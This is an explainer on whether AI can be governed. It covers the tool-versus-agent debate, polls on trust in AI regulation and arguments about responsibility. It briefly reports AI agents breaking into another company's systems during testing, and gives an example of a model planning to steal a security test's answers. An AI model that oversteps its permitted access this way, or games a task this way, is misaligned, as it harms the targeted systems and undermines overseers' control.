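# Can AI be governed? Skepticism about AI regulation and the dispute over whether AI is a tool or an agent

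## What people mean by "AI is only a tool" and "AI cannot be governed"

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work once thought to need human intelligence, such as writing, programming or planning a journey. The current debate centres on systems built on large language models, which are programs that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train on very large collections of text, and that produce text or computer code in reply to a request. In the past few years, developers have connected these models to browsers, payment systems and other software, so a model's output can now trigger actions in that software. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt gives the early example of OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which could order groceries and book flights by typing and clicking in a web browser.

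Governments, courts and companies have begun to set rules for AI systems, and they face two disputes. The first is about what an AI system is. Those who take the tool view see it as an instrument, so they place responsibility and rules on the people who make and use it. Those who take the agent view say some AI systems choose their own steps toward a goal, so rules written for tools leave gaps. The second dispute is about whether anyone can govern AI at all, and whether there should be rules specifically for AI. These are separate questions, so someone can call AI a tool and still support regulating it. The two disputes are easily confused, and much of the confusion comes from the word "agent".

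### Three meanings of "agent"

In computing, an agent is software that takes actions toward a goal. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) defines AI agents as language models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal", though Willison has also called the word "agent" on its own "infuriatingly vague". *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) gives a stricter definition, under which an agent needs a goal, a memory that lasts from one interaction to the next, and a component that works out what to do while the program runs. This definition excludes language models that keep no memory and robots that follow a preset path.

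To an engineer, "tool" and "agent" need not be opposites, because software can be an agent in the computing sense without having goals of its own. *We the Doomers*, an essay from Western University in Canada, describes agents its author worked with at IBM that worked out which warehouse aisle should supply a bulk order. People set that goal, as they always have for such programs. The law professor Deven Desai and the computer scientist Mark Riedl go further in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), writing that in computer science agents simply are "tools or instruments that augment our capacity".

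Philosophers mean something more demanding by "agent." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act. The standard account explains action by intention, and intention by the mental states that cause the action. Some rival accounts allow for agents that are incapable of intentional action. But the usual picture of an agent is a being with intentions, and that is what most people have in mind when they deny that a machine could be one.

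In law, an agent is someone who acts for somebody else, the principal. Kolt starts from the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American common law, as do Desai and Riedl. Under its definition, both parties agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent then owes the principal loyalty, and can lose pay or be sued for disloyalty. Software gives no such consent, as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) also stresses. A comment in the Restatement classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt points out that the comment qualifies this with "at present", and cites scholars who would treat certain programs as legal agents.

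Desai and Riedl explain the law with an example that shows how these meanings get confused. At three in the afternoon, a manager hands an assistant an urgent document, says it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably had legal authority to do this, because a reasonable person who knew the same things could have believed the manager would approve. The manager must therefore bear the cost.

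Suppose a program takes the assistant's place, with the same instruction and the same bill. An engineer says the agent chose FedEx, meaning that no human picked the carrier. A philosopher objects that the program chose nothing, since it had no intentions. A lawyer takes "agent" in the legal sense and asks whether it acted within its authority, but finds that the usual test can't be applied, because the program never agreed to act for anyone and has no beliefs that a court could call reasonable. The three could disagree about whether the program is an agent while agreeing on every fact about what it did.

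The historian Yuval Harari said in a television interview that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Anoush Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, replied that an agent must act with forethought and intention and be able to reflect on itself, and that current machines cannot do this. Harari's use of "agent" is close to the computing sense and Margaryan's is philosophical, so each could accept much of what the other says about how the machines behave. Even if they agreed on a definition, they would still differ over whether such machines can take power away from people.

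Writers on governance mostly use "AI agent" in the computing sense, to mean a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and uses other software to carry it out. Kolt uses a similar definition and sets the philosophical questions aside. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a literature review, reports that the term still had no clear legal definition at the end of 2025.

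### Governance, regulation and what a rule attaches to

Governance covers the ways a society steers a technology, including law, technical standards, liability for harm, company policy and custom. Regulation is the part of governance that consists of binding public rules. A bank that forbids its staff to paste customer files into a chatbot is governing AI without a regulator's involvement. Lawyers use the term "soft law" for programmes that create real expectations that the state does not directly enforce. Desai and Riedl propose that developers train AI agents on the duties of loyalty that bind human agents, and they classify this proposal as soft law.

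Some proposals combine public and private regulation. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators, which would compete to invent the methods.

"AI cannot be governed" is a much broader claim than "legislators write poor AI statutes". *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* makes the narrower claim. It measures eight European Union digital laws against fourteen criteria of adaptivity and finds many review clauses and monitoring duties, but little capacity to respond to what the monitoring reveals. A reader could accept all of these findings and still trust courts, insurers or standards bodies to do better.

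A rule also has to apply to something, which could be a use, a model, a company or a running agent. For example, if an employer's AI agent sorts job applications, a rule could apply to any of these four.

A rule can apply to a particular use of AI, such as hiring, or to the underlying language model, however it is later used. Illinois, for example, prohibits the use of AI in hiring decisions with discriminatory outcomes. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, the economist Roland Fryer calls the goal reasonable but complains that the law defines AI so broadly that it may cover centuries-old statistical methods. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* recounts how the European Union added a chapter on general-purpose models to its AI Act after drafting had begun.

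A rule on the company applies to the developer, which trained the model, or to the deployer, which put it to use. New York's RAISE Act, for example, places duties on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A rule on the running agent would apply while the program works. It could specify which accounts the agent may open, what record it must leave, and when a person has to approve the next step. Singapore has issued a framework for agentic AI aimed at this stage, but it is nonbinding guidance.

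The question in choosing among the four is where to find most easily what the financial writer Dan Davies (2026), in *a bad tool always blames the workman*, calls the "regulatable surface". Davies thinks the word "agent" makes the search harder, because its connotations distract from questions that would be obvious if everyone spoke of a "macro for organising and keeping track of LLM prompts". A macro is a recorded series of commands, of the kind office workers use in spreadsheets.

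### Four claims that people run together

With these terms in hand it is possible to pull apart four claims that often travel as a package.

- AI is a tool.
- AI cannot be governed, whatever one would wish. Call this the feasibility objection.
- AI should not have special rules, even if somebody could enforce them. This is the desirability objection.
- Autonomy and scale call for new rules. Autonomy here is how much a system does between one human decision and the next. Scale is how many copies of it run, how fast, and how many people they affect.

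None of the four claims entails or rules out any of the others. Cars and prescription drugs are tools with many specific rules, while hammers are tools with almost none, so calling AI a tool leaves open whether it should have special rules. It also leaves open whether anyone can enforce them, since a computer file that anybody can copy is a tool and may be very hard to police. Nor would AI be ungovernable just because it wasn't a tool, since the law governs employees and corporations, which are not tools.

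The feasibility and desirability objections are easy to confuse because both lead to no AI law. But one person can want strict rules and believe they can't be enforced, while another thinks the same rules are enforceable but a bad idea. The feasibility objection also doesn't refute the claim about autonomy and scale, because AI could need governing even if no one can govern it.

The desirability objection is compatible with the claim that autonomy and scale call for new rules, although the two look more contradictory than any other pair. The new rules need not be specific to AI. A legislature worried about fast, unsupervised software could write one law for all automated systems, including stock-trading programs, without mentioning AI. Someone may also want special rules for AI for reasons unrelated to autonomy, such as faked photographs or biased hiring.

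The two claims are logically independent, but each can still be evidence about the other. If a person supervises every step a system takes, it is easier to find somebody to hold responsible, which weakens the case for new rules. The difference between tool and agent may also be a matter of degree. Eliza Mik, reviewing Kolt for the online journal Jotwell in November 2025, noted that crossing the line from tool to actor is supposed to trigger a different legal regime, and asked when exactly that happens.

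Writers combine these two claims in different ways. Cal Newport (2026), in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, describes an AI agent as a relatively straightforward program running in a loop, with nobody inside it plotting anything, and asks regulators for "strong constraints" on such programs. Desai and Riedl also hold that "AI Agents are not human; they are tools", but they expect existing technical and legal arrangements to be enough, with continual improvements in how developers train the models. Kolt describes AI agents as "not mere tools, but *actors*".

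Someone can reject the view that AI is a tool without accepting that it is an agent. The political theorist Roy Heidelberg (2024), in *What's old is new*, sees AI as the perfection of bureaucracy, potentially beyond human understanding and control. His conference paper *Confronting AI* adds that regulating AI increases the dependence that regulation is meant to contain. *Governing Hyperobjects* instead compares AI to global warming or the internet, as something too spread out in space and time for existing frameworks to handle.

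| Author | What is AI? | Can anyone govern it? | Does it need new rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newport | A tool; an "agent" is an ordinary program in a loop | Yes | Yes, for loops that run unsupervised, with stringent liability |
| Desai and Riedl | A tool | Yes | Largely no; existing governance can adapt |
| Margaryan | A tool that should stay under human control | Yes | Wants AI governed; takes no stand on special rules |
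| Kolt | In the case of AI agents, an actor | Yes | Yes, new legal and technical infrastructure |
| Heidelberg | Bureaucracy perfected | Very doubtful | Rules tend to deepen reliance on AI |

Newport and Kolt both want new rules, though they disagree about what an AI agent is. Newport agrees with Desai and Riedl about what an agent is but disagrees with them about the rules.

### Why the dispute sharpened in 2026

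The dispute predates 2026, but that year both the way people used AI and the news about it changed. For about two years, a programmer had typed a request, read the answer and typed the next one. As O'Reilly's *loop engineering* put it, "the agent is a tool and you are holding it the entire time". By June, Osmani's *Loop Engineering* (2026) described programmers who write loops that prompt the agents for them, and quoted the head of Anthropic's coding product, who had stopped prompting the model by hand. Then in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Newport's *Did OpenAI’s New Model “Go Rogue”?* (2026) collected the headlines, one of which invoked *The Terminator*. Several writers objected to the vocabulary without dismissing the danger. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) called "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism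 but reported that worried researchers wanted a slowdown, and the subtitle of Archer and Suhendra's *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026) is "But they still pose risks." What to call these systems had also become a practical question for people drafting laws, and lawmakers were taking different approaches. Steven Koonin of the Hoover Institution lists a December 2025 presidential order against state AI laws, a March 2026 request that Congress set a single national standard, and a June 2026 order that invited leading developers to share their models with federal evaluators and ruled out mandatory licensing. In Europe, the AI Act was already in force, and OpenAI disclosed the July break-in to the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

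## What surveys show about public and expert doubt

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults between February 17 and 23, 2026. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Only 5% had "quite a bit" or "a great deal" of confidence in the government, and 8% had that much in companies (Pew Research Center, 2026).

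Some of these doubters may distrust the officials in charge. Others may accept the feasibility objection that no government could do the job. Pew's question doesn't separate the two groups, but Pew also asked it in 2024, and the change since then offers a clue.

### How the parties swapped places

In August 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, the figure had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats. The national figure rose only from 62% to 67% because the shifts in the two parties partly offset each other. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

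Over those eighteen months, each party's supporters trusted the government more when their own side held the White House. AI systems also improved a great deal in that time, but if people had been judging how hard the technology is to regulate, trust should have moved in the same direction in both parties. A good part of the doubt must therefore be about who is in charge.

Partisanship can't explain all of this doubt, since 54% of Democrats lacked confidence under Biden and 61% of Republicans did under Trump. These respondents may distrust Washington in general, or they may think AI is too hard to regulate.

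The parties' opinions of AI itself have flipped in the same way. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 adults from July 5 to August 1, 2026. Since late 2024, confidence in AI to act in the public interest had fallen from 56% to 44% among Democrats and risen from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Yet majorities in both parties wanted strict regulation, at 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans. The sample was not random, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than the exact percentages.

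### People who distrust the government still want rules

Four other polls from 2026 measured demand for regulation or for slower AI development. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project that also publishes advice on political messaging, published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The fourth is the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

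| Poll | Who and when | What it asked, in paraphrase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 adult US citizens, February 17 to March 20, 2026 | Has the government done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 65%, about right 26%, too much 8% |
| Navigator Research | Americans, October 2026 | Do you want more or less regulation of AI? | More 66%, less 12% |
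| Labow, for AP-NORC | 2,140 US adults, September 24 to 28, 2026 | Is AI developing too fast? How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | Too fast 64%; extremely or very important, about 80% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, released September 30, 2026 | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |

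Navigator's result is within a point of Annenberg's, so Navigator's politics don't seem to have inflated it. Most Republicans wanted more regulation in both polls, 61% in Navigator's and 53% in Annenberg's.

People can consistently distrust the government and still want it to do more, just as someone can think the police do a poor job and want more policing. But people who believed that nobody could govern AI would have much less reason to ask for more rules. So most of the doubt in these polls is probably about the people who would do the governing, and only some of it is about whether AI can be governed.

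Navigator found a similar pattern when it asked people to pick up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside government and industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration with 33%, and AI companies and an international organisation with 21% each. Only 17% trusted nobody on the list. People who think regulation is hopeless would probably be in that 17%, along with people who would have preferred a regulator that wasn't listed. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. But in the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults said they could trust neither party to do a good job on AI.

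The apparent size of the majority for regulation depends partly on how pollsters ask the question. Annenberg's three answers cover 99% of its respondents, so almost nobody is counted as undecided. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data about AI, includes a 2025 survey of all 50 states that offered "not sure" as an answer. In that survey, 41% feared that federal regulation would not go far enough, 27% feared that it would go too far, and about a third were unsure. The balance still favours regulation, but less decisively than in Annenberg's survey.

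People also care more about the cost of living than about AI. When Navigator asked respondents in October 2026 to name the top five issues for the president and Congress, 61% named inflation and the cost of living and 21% named AI. The share naming AI had tripled since the previous December.

### Whether anyone has asked if AI can be governed

None of these polls included a question that directly addressed whether AI can be governed, and some questions presuppose that it can. In a YouGov study of almost 25,000 people in 12 countries, mostly from late 2025, English, Posthofen and colleagues offered a choice between letting AI develop freely and having governments put "effective regulations" in place, even if that slowed AI down. Neither option suits someone who thinks no regulation would be effective. Majorities in every country chose regulation, from 55% in Romania to 78% in Great Britain,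 with 71% in the United States.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults from September 29 to October 5, 2025, for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). One answer option was that companies should develop expert-level AI only after someone has confirmed that it can be controlled and made safe. The institute adds the people who chose this to those who would never allow such AI, and reports that together they form a majority. That total doesn't show how many people think control is impossible rather than unproven.

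The survey question closest to whether AI can be governed comes from a poll reported by Android Central, in which 63% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become so advanced that "humans won't be able to control it anymore". That question is about losing control of a future machine, not about failing to regulate the companies that build today's. The answers also may not be very firm. In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, so at least 24% of respondents must have called both outcomes likely, even though the two are hard to reconcile.

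Other questions sound relevant but do not measure whether people think AI can be regulated. Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans how much control they had over whether AI was used in their own lives. Imagining the Digital Future, a centre at Elon University in North Carolina, asked whether developers can design AI systems to make decisions in people's best interests, and found opinion split. But a well-designed system could still lack a competent regulator, and a badly designed one could be easy to ban.

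Interviews suggest why the feeling of having no control over AI is hard to interpret. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He was talking about himself, so a pollster could not tell from his answer whether he thought Congress was equally powerless.

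### What the public fears from tools and agents

Quinnipiac asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were the greater concern for 52% and AI agents for 33%, even though the poll followed a summer of warnings about rogue agents. Most people therefore saw users as the greater danger, as the tool view does. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so many people evidently worry about AI's makers too.

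But the question is about fear, which is an imperfect guide to what people think AI is. Someone who fully accepts the agent view could still be more afraid of criminals. People who fear other people more may also fear the machines. In Quinnipiac's survey, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

Many survey respondents may not have AI agents in mind. In February 2026, Pew asked people to name the first type of AI they thought of. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% named robots and science fiction and less than 0.5% named AI agents. When a pollster asks about "AI" without explaining the term, many people are probably judging a program that answers questions, whereas the agent view is about programs that carry out tasks.

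The Rutgers survey avoids this problem by asking about particular decisions. Fewer than one in ten adults would let AI decide alone who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. More would accept AI helping a person decide, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. Between 45% and 54% wanted no AI in these decisions. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said that "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things." People seem to object to AI making high-stakes decisions alone, whether or not they would call it an agent.

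RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* similarly found that 54% agreed AI would change the workforce as other technological tools have, yet more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans did not trust AI to make ethical decisions. Calling AI a tool evidently doesn't determine how much people want to leave to it.

### Experts are more excited but nearly as doubtful

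AI experts are much more enthusiastic about AI than the public is, but they have almost as little faith in the government to regulate it. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, compared Pew surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts from the second half of 2024. Pew drew its experts from people who had written or presented work for AI conferences. It found that 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. But 53% of the experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 62% of the public. In both groups, more people feared that regulation would not go far enough than feared it would go too far.

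Experts' answers to some questions varied with where they worked. Among those at universities, 60% lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups held similar views on the government. The survey doesn't show why they differed on companies. Industry experts may know more about what companies do to keep AI safe, or they may be reluctant to criticise their own industry.

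These figures are old for such a fast-moving subject. Pew finished surveying the experts in October 2024, before Trump returned to office and OpenAI released Operator, and some may have changed their minds since. Newer expert surveys mostly ask about other things. Stanford HAI describes one by the Forecasting Research Institute that asked experts and the public to predict how AI would develop. On AI's capabilities, the public's forecasts matched the experts' in only 9% of cases, and where they differed, the public usually expected slower progress. If the experts are right, regulators have less time than most people think. But these forecasts don't show whether experts' trust in regulators has changed since 2024.

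### Trust varies far more between countries

Americans were the least likely to trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly in a 30-country survey of 23,216 adults, which the polling company Ipsos conducted in March and April 2025. According to Stanford HAI, 31% of Americans trusted their government to do so, compared with 54% of respondents overall. The share was 32% in Japan, 76% in Indonesia and 81% in Singapore.

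The 50-point gap between Singapore and the United States more likely reflects what people think of their governments, or how freely they criticise them to a pollster, than how governable AI is. All these governments face much the same technology, often from the same companies.

The exact numbers are less reliable than the ranking. In the same spring, Pew found that 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. Part of the difference from Ipsos may come from the wording, since Ipsos used "responsibly" instead of "effectively", and from the answer choices.

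Support for regulation abroad also depends on what people think they would give up for it. A 2026 survey by Ipsos and Google asked whether it mattered more to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI or to protect affected industries through regulation. Across the countries surveyed, 58% chose advancing science and medicine and 41% chose protecting industries. YouGov's respondents, by contrast, weighed regulation against the industry's freedom to develop AI. People may want firm rules for AI companies but not want to give up medical advances to protect existing industries.

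### Opposition to local data centers

Many Americans also object to data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center poll, 49% opposed new ones in their area (31% strongly), 21% supported them, and 30% were neutral. Fortune reported that data centers had become prominent in major midterm races by October 2026.

Annenberg's researchers mention communities worried about energy costs and local effects. A person could share these worries about data centers without caring what the models inside them do, so opposition to data centers is weak evidence of support for rules on AI models or agents.

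## The case that AI systems are tools

Quinnipiac's respondents feared people who use AI more than they feared AI agents acting alone. People who see AI as a tool agree with that ranking, and they usually begin their case by explaining how an AI agent works. They say that people wrote or trained every part of it, and that no part needs wishes of its own to do what it does.

### The prompt loop

Engineers call the program that prompts the language model a harness. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, describes how the two work together:

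1. The harness sends the model a prompt that describes the task and asks for the next step.
2. The model returns text that suggests an action.
3. The harness carries out the action with other software.
4. The harness writes a new prompt that adds what happened, and asks again.

Doctorow (2026), in *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, follows the loop through a hacking contest, in which teams try to break into a practice server. A short program sends the model a description of the contest and a question about how to start. The model's reply lists commands that would reveal which software the server runs. The program runs those commands and puts the output, along with everything else that has happened so far, into its next prompt, because the model keeps nothing from the previous exchange.

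On long jobs, the history becomes too long for the prompt. Newport explains that the harness can then prompt the model for a broader step and start a second loop, with a short, fresh prompt, for that step alone. The second loop can start a third. The industry calls the result an "agent swarm", but Newport thinks "prompt management strategy" is a better description. These systems also appear determined because, according to *The Coming Loop*, an essay about coding agents, a second program checks whether the task is finished when the model stops. If it isn't, that program sends another message or passes the task to another machine.

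An agent's apparent memory is therefore stored text, and its apparent persistence comes from an instruction to repeat. Newport also argues that agents do things their makers never wanted because language models learn to produce text that could plausibly have appeared in their training data. A plausible next step may be one that no sensible person would take. A junior engineer asked to test a server's security knows that stealing the answers would defeat the purpose, but a model may output a plan to steal them because such twists are common in the stories and riddles it learned from. Newport compares running such a system unsupervised to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog in the hope that it will tidy the garden. Nobody would say the dog had "gone rogue" if it jumped the fence and damaged the neighbours' cars.

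Newport adds that other powerful systems don't cause these worries. Tesla's driving software and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, don't use a language model to write their plans. He concludes that the erratic behaviour comes from one design, which companies chose. A reader replied beneath the post that the same corporate groups own both kinds of system, since Google's parent company owns AlphaFold's maker and Elon Musk controls both Tesla and a language-model company. The reader argued that these groups could easily find a better planner if one were available.

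Newport's account of training is also too simple. Developers train models to predict text but also reward them for completing tasks, so a model's output partly reflects what has worked before. "Plausible text" therefore no longer fully describes that output, although this training doesn't give the model intentions.

### Davies's office macro

Davies illustrates the loop with a macro, a recorded series of commands. Suppose an office worker often needs help writing macros and decides to automate the requests. The first version, which saves very few keystrokes, picks a friend from a list, emails a request for advice, waits, and shows the reply on the screen.

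Some friends send finished code, so the worker changes the macro to run any code it finds in a reply. If the code works, the macro sends a thank-you note and stops; otherwise it pastes the output into another email and waits for a new suggestion. The worker is now running code that nobody in the office has checked, and an incompetent friend or a practical joker could wreck the computer.

The worker keeps adding features to the macro. When a reply links to Stack Exchange, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, the macro downloads and runs any code it finds there. When one friend runs out of ideas, it forwards the whole history to another. When a friend recommends breaking the job into steps, it sends a separate email about each step and combines the answers.

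Finally, the worker replaces the friends with a chatbot. Davies says the macro now does exactly what an AI agent does: "It saves keystrokes, is what it does." Davies admits a real macro couldn't tell when a friend had given up, but asks readers to suspend disbelief.

The comparison is meant to change where people look for the fault. AI companies tend to treat a misbehaving agent as a sign that the model needs better training. In the office comparison, that is like the worker telling the IT department that the answer is "some new mates who are not practical jokers", when the department wants the worker to stop running unknown code. Davies draws on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's idea of machines as amplifiers of human intelligence, with a responsible person in the loop checking the results. The macro repeats too many times without a check by anyone who knows the context. A person who keeps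 feeding an unpredictable program its own output can't claim that the outcome was unforeseeable.

Davies points out that the comparison fails in two respects, because the world has no IT department and because banning AI agents would sacrifice far more than banning one worker's macro.

A third problem matters more for the tool view. The macro is plainly not an agent, but the friends are. They understand the emails, have ideas and may play jokes, and if one of them deliberately sent destructive code, the worker could reasonably blame that friend. The comparison therefore shows that the loop has no purposes of its own, but not that whatever answers the emails has none, because people answer them at first and a chatbot then replaces those people without comment. A defender of the tool view still needs to argue that the model itself has no purposes.

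Davies credits Doctorow, who credits Newport, so the three are not independent sources. Their description of the loop is sound, and *The Coming Loop* gives much the same one from an engineer's perspective, but the conclusion that the model is only a tool needs other support.

### Models as cultural and social technologies

The most developed argument about the model itself is in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), written by a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist. It describes large models as "a new kind of cultural and social technology" that lets people use information others have accumulated, as print and library catalogues do. Like a market or a bureaucracy, a model also condenses a huge amount of detail into something people can act on. A buyer doesn't need to know how a farm produces wheat because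 the price sums up what matters, although prices, like models, leave a lot out.

On this account, a person who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters went into the training data and with the workers who rated the model's answers, rather than with an intelligent assistant. Farrell and colleagues think people mistake the machine for an agent because they find large social systems easier to imagine as characters, and they call chatbots the successors to Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

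Cosma Shalizi, the statistician among them, makes the point more technically and more bluntly in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), a post for which he says the others "are not to be blamed". A language model estimates the probability of each next piece of text given the text before it, P(next text | prompt), and produces a reply by repeatedly drawing from that distribution. Changing the prompt changes the probabilities. So a request to act as an agent, Shalizi argues, just makes the model produce the sort of text that tends to follow a description of an agent. He also denies that models reason, plan, or have even the kind of goal a thermostat has.

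The last claim is now the hardest to defend. Models write and carry out plans with many steps, whatever happens inside them, and anyone who defines planning to exclude this needs to justify the definition. Describing a model in terms of probabilities does not by itself show that it lacks purposes, just as describing a person in terms of nerve cells does not show that the person lacks them. The argument is stronger when it rests on what models lack. Farrell and colleagues say that people and other animals can perceive a changing world, revise their picture of it and form new goals. They accept that artificial systems might one day do this, but consider present ones very far from it. They were writing about models in March 2025, before it was common to run a model in a loop for days and give it new information about the results of each action.

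*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) discusses their view alongside research on AI systems that add new things to human culture, including game strategies and scientific results. Its main example is a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The program had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move, which it had learned by playing against itself. Such cases are evidence that AI can do more than repeat what people have already said. But they don't make AI an agent, since a market also produces prices that nobody planned, and a market isn't an agent.

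Farrell and Shalizi maintain their position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making, and ask instead how the models shift power between groups of people. Their view fits awkwardly with the idea that AI is like a hammer, because a social technology such as a market has no single person holding or directing it, though it is not an agent either. But like the rest of the tool camp, they believe the important relationships are between people.

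### The argument from norms and penalties

If AI has no purposes, it may seem to follow that society can't govern it at all. The argument runs as follows.

1. To govern something socially is to steer it with norms, and with penalties for breaking them.
2. Norms and penalties steer only those who can understand the norm and fear the penalty.
3. Software can do neither.
4. So nobody can govern software socially, and "governing AI" can only mean governing people.

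Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, has argued something close to this for years. *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bryson, 2019) says that law and regulation rest on persuading humans, and that AI doesn't change this. The published chapter (2020) has a section headed "AI Itself Cannot Be Dissuaded by Law or Treaty". In *How Do We Hold AI Itself Accountable*, Bryson says that a legal person must meet two conditions. It must be able to know the law and carry it out, and the law's penalties must dissuade it. Bryson mentions building projects whose backers want them to go bankrupt because that helps to launder money. A legal person of that kind already fails the second condition.

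Courts once put animals on trial. An essay in the European Review of Books observes that modern criminal law stopped blaming those who lack a guilty mind, such as pigs and small children, and asks whether people must now do the same when the perpetrator is a robot. Premise 3 implies that software, like a pig, lacks a guilty mind.

Language models make half of that premise doubtful. A developer can put a rule in the prompt, and the model will often produce output that follows the rule and can also generate an explanation for it. No pig could do that, whether or not it counts as understanding. The half about penalties is more plausible. A fine costs a program nothing, and deleting one copy leaves the others running. Engineers do speak of rewards and penalties when they train a model to produce some kinds of output less often, but they are adjusting a machine, much as a mechanic adjusts a brake.

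Premise 1 is the weak one, because governments already regulate products that can't understand the law or fear punishment. They set standards for car brakes and lights, drug regulators use trial evidence to decide whether a drug may go on sale, and aviation authorities can ground every aircraft of one type until the manufacturer repairs a fault. Farrell and colleagues make the same point about print and financial markets, which they compare to AI. Societies responded to print with libel law and to financial markets with deposit insurance and a securities regulator, although these institutions worked unevenly and needed constant revision.

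A defender can reply that the brake standard binds the carmaker, who can read it and who pays the fine. That is true, but it makes the conclusion much less interesting. Every rule needs a person or an organisation to obey it, but the rule can still set detailed requirements for the machine. A law could forbid a company to run any purchasing agent that can spend more than $200 without a person's approval, which would give the company a duty defined by what its software can do. In this sense it is true that "governing AI can only mean governing people", but it is equally true of aircraft, which are among the most heavily regulated machines.

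The argument does show that the law must be able to reach someone who can change what the machine does. For a car with bad brakes, that is usually the manufacturer. If an AI system ever ran where no one could alter or stop it, punishing people afterward might still be just, but it wouldn't change what the system did.

### Who gets excused when people say "agent"

Bryson and Margaryan think that how people describe AI is also a moral matter, because a company can escape blame if people treat its machine as responsible. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) explains that the title means "servants you own", not people you own. The chapter calls a digital assistant an agent and an actor in the computing sense, but Bryson objects to holding it responsible. Bryson argues that no robot would exist without deliberate human decisions, so responsibility for what it does should work as it does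 for any other tool. The operator is normally at fault for damage, and the manufacturer is at fault if the robot was badly made.

Bryson compares blaming a robot to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees, as "bad apples". The soldiers may have been culpable, but ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command that created the conditions. Another example is an unstaffed English railway station. When a train misses its stop there at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or to find a taxi for a passenger with a flight to catch. The railway has saved a salary and lowered the standard of service it must answer for, from what a reasonable employee would do to what the ticket machine can do.

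Bryson has since called the chapter early work, but has kept its conclusion. Bryson (2016), in *Robots Are Owned, Owners Are Taxed*, warned that legal personhood for robots would let people dump responsibility "into a pit that you cannot sue or punish". Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017), in *Of, For, and By the People*, concluded that the difficulty of holding "electronic persons" to account outweighed any moral interests that personhood might protect. Bryson (2026), in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, adds that anything a company can manufacture and copy quickly would, if given responsibility, become "just a vector of power for capital", because the company could produce as many scapegoats as it needed.

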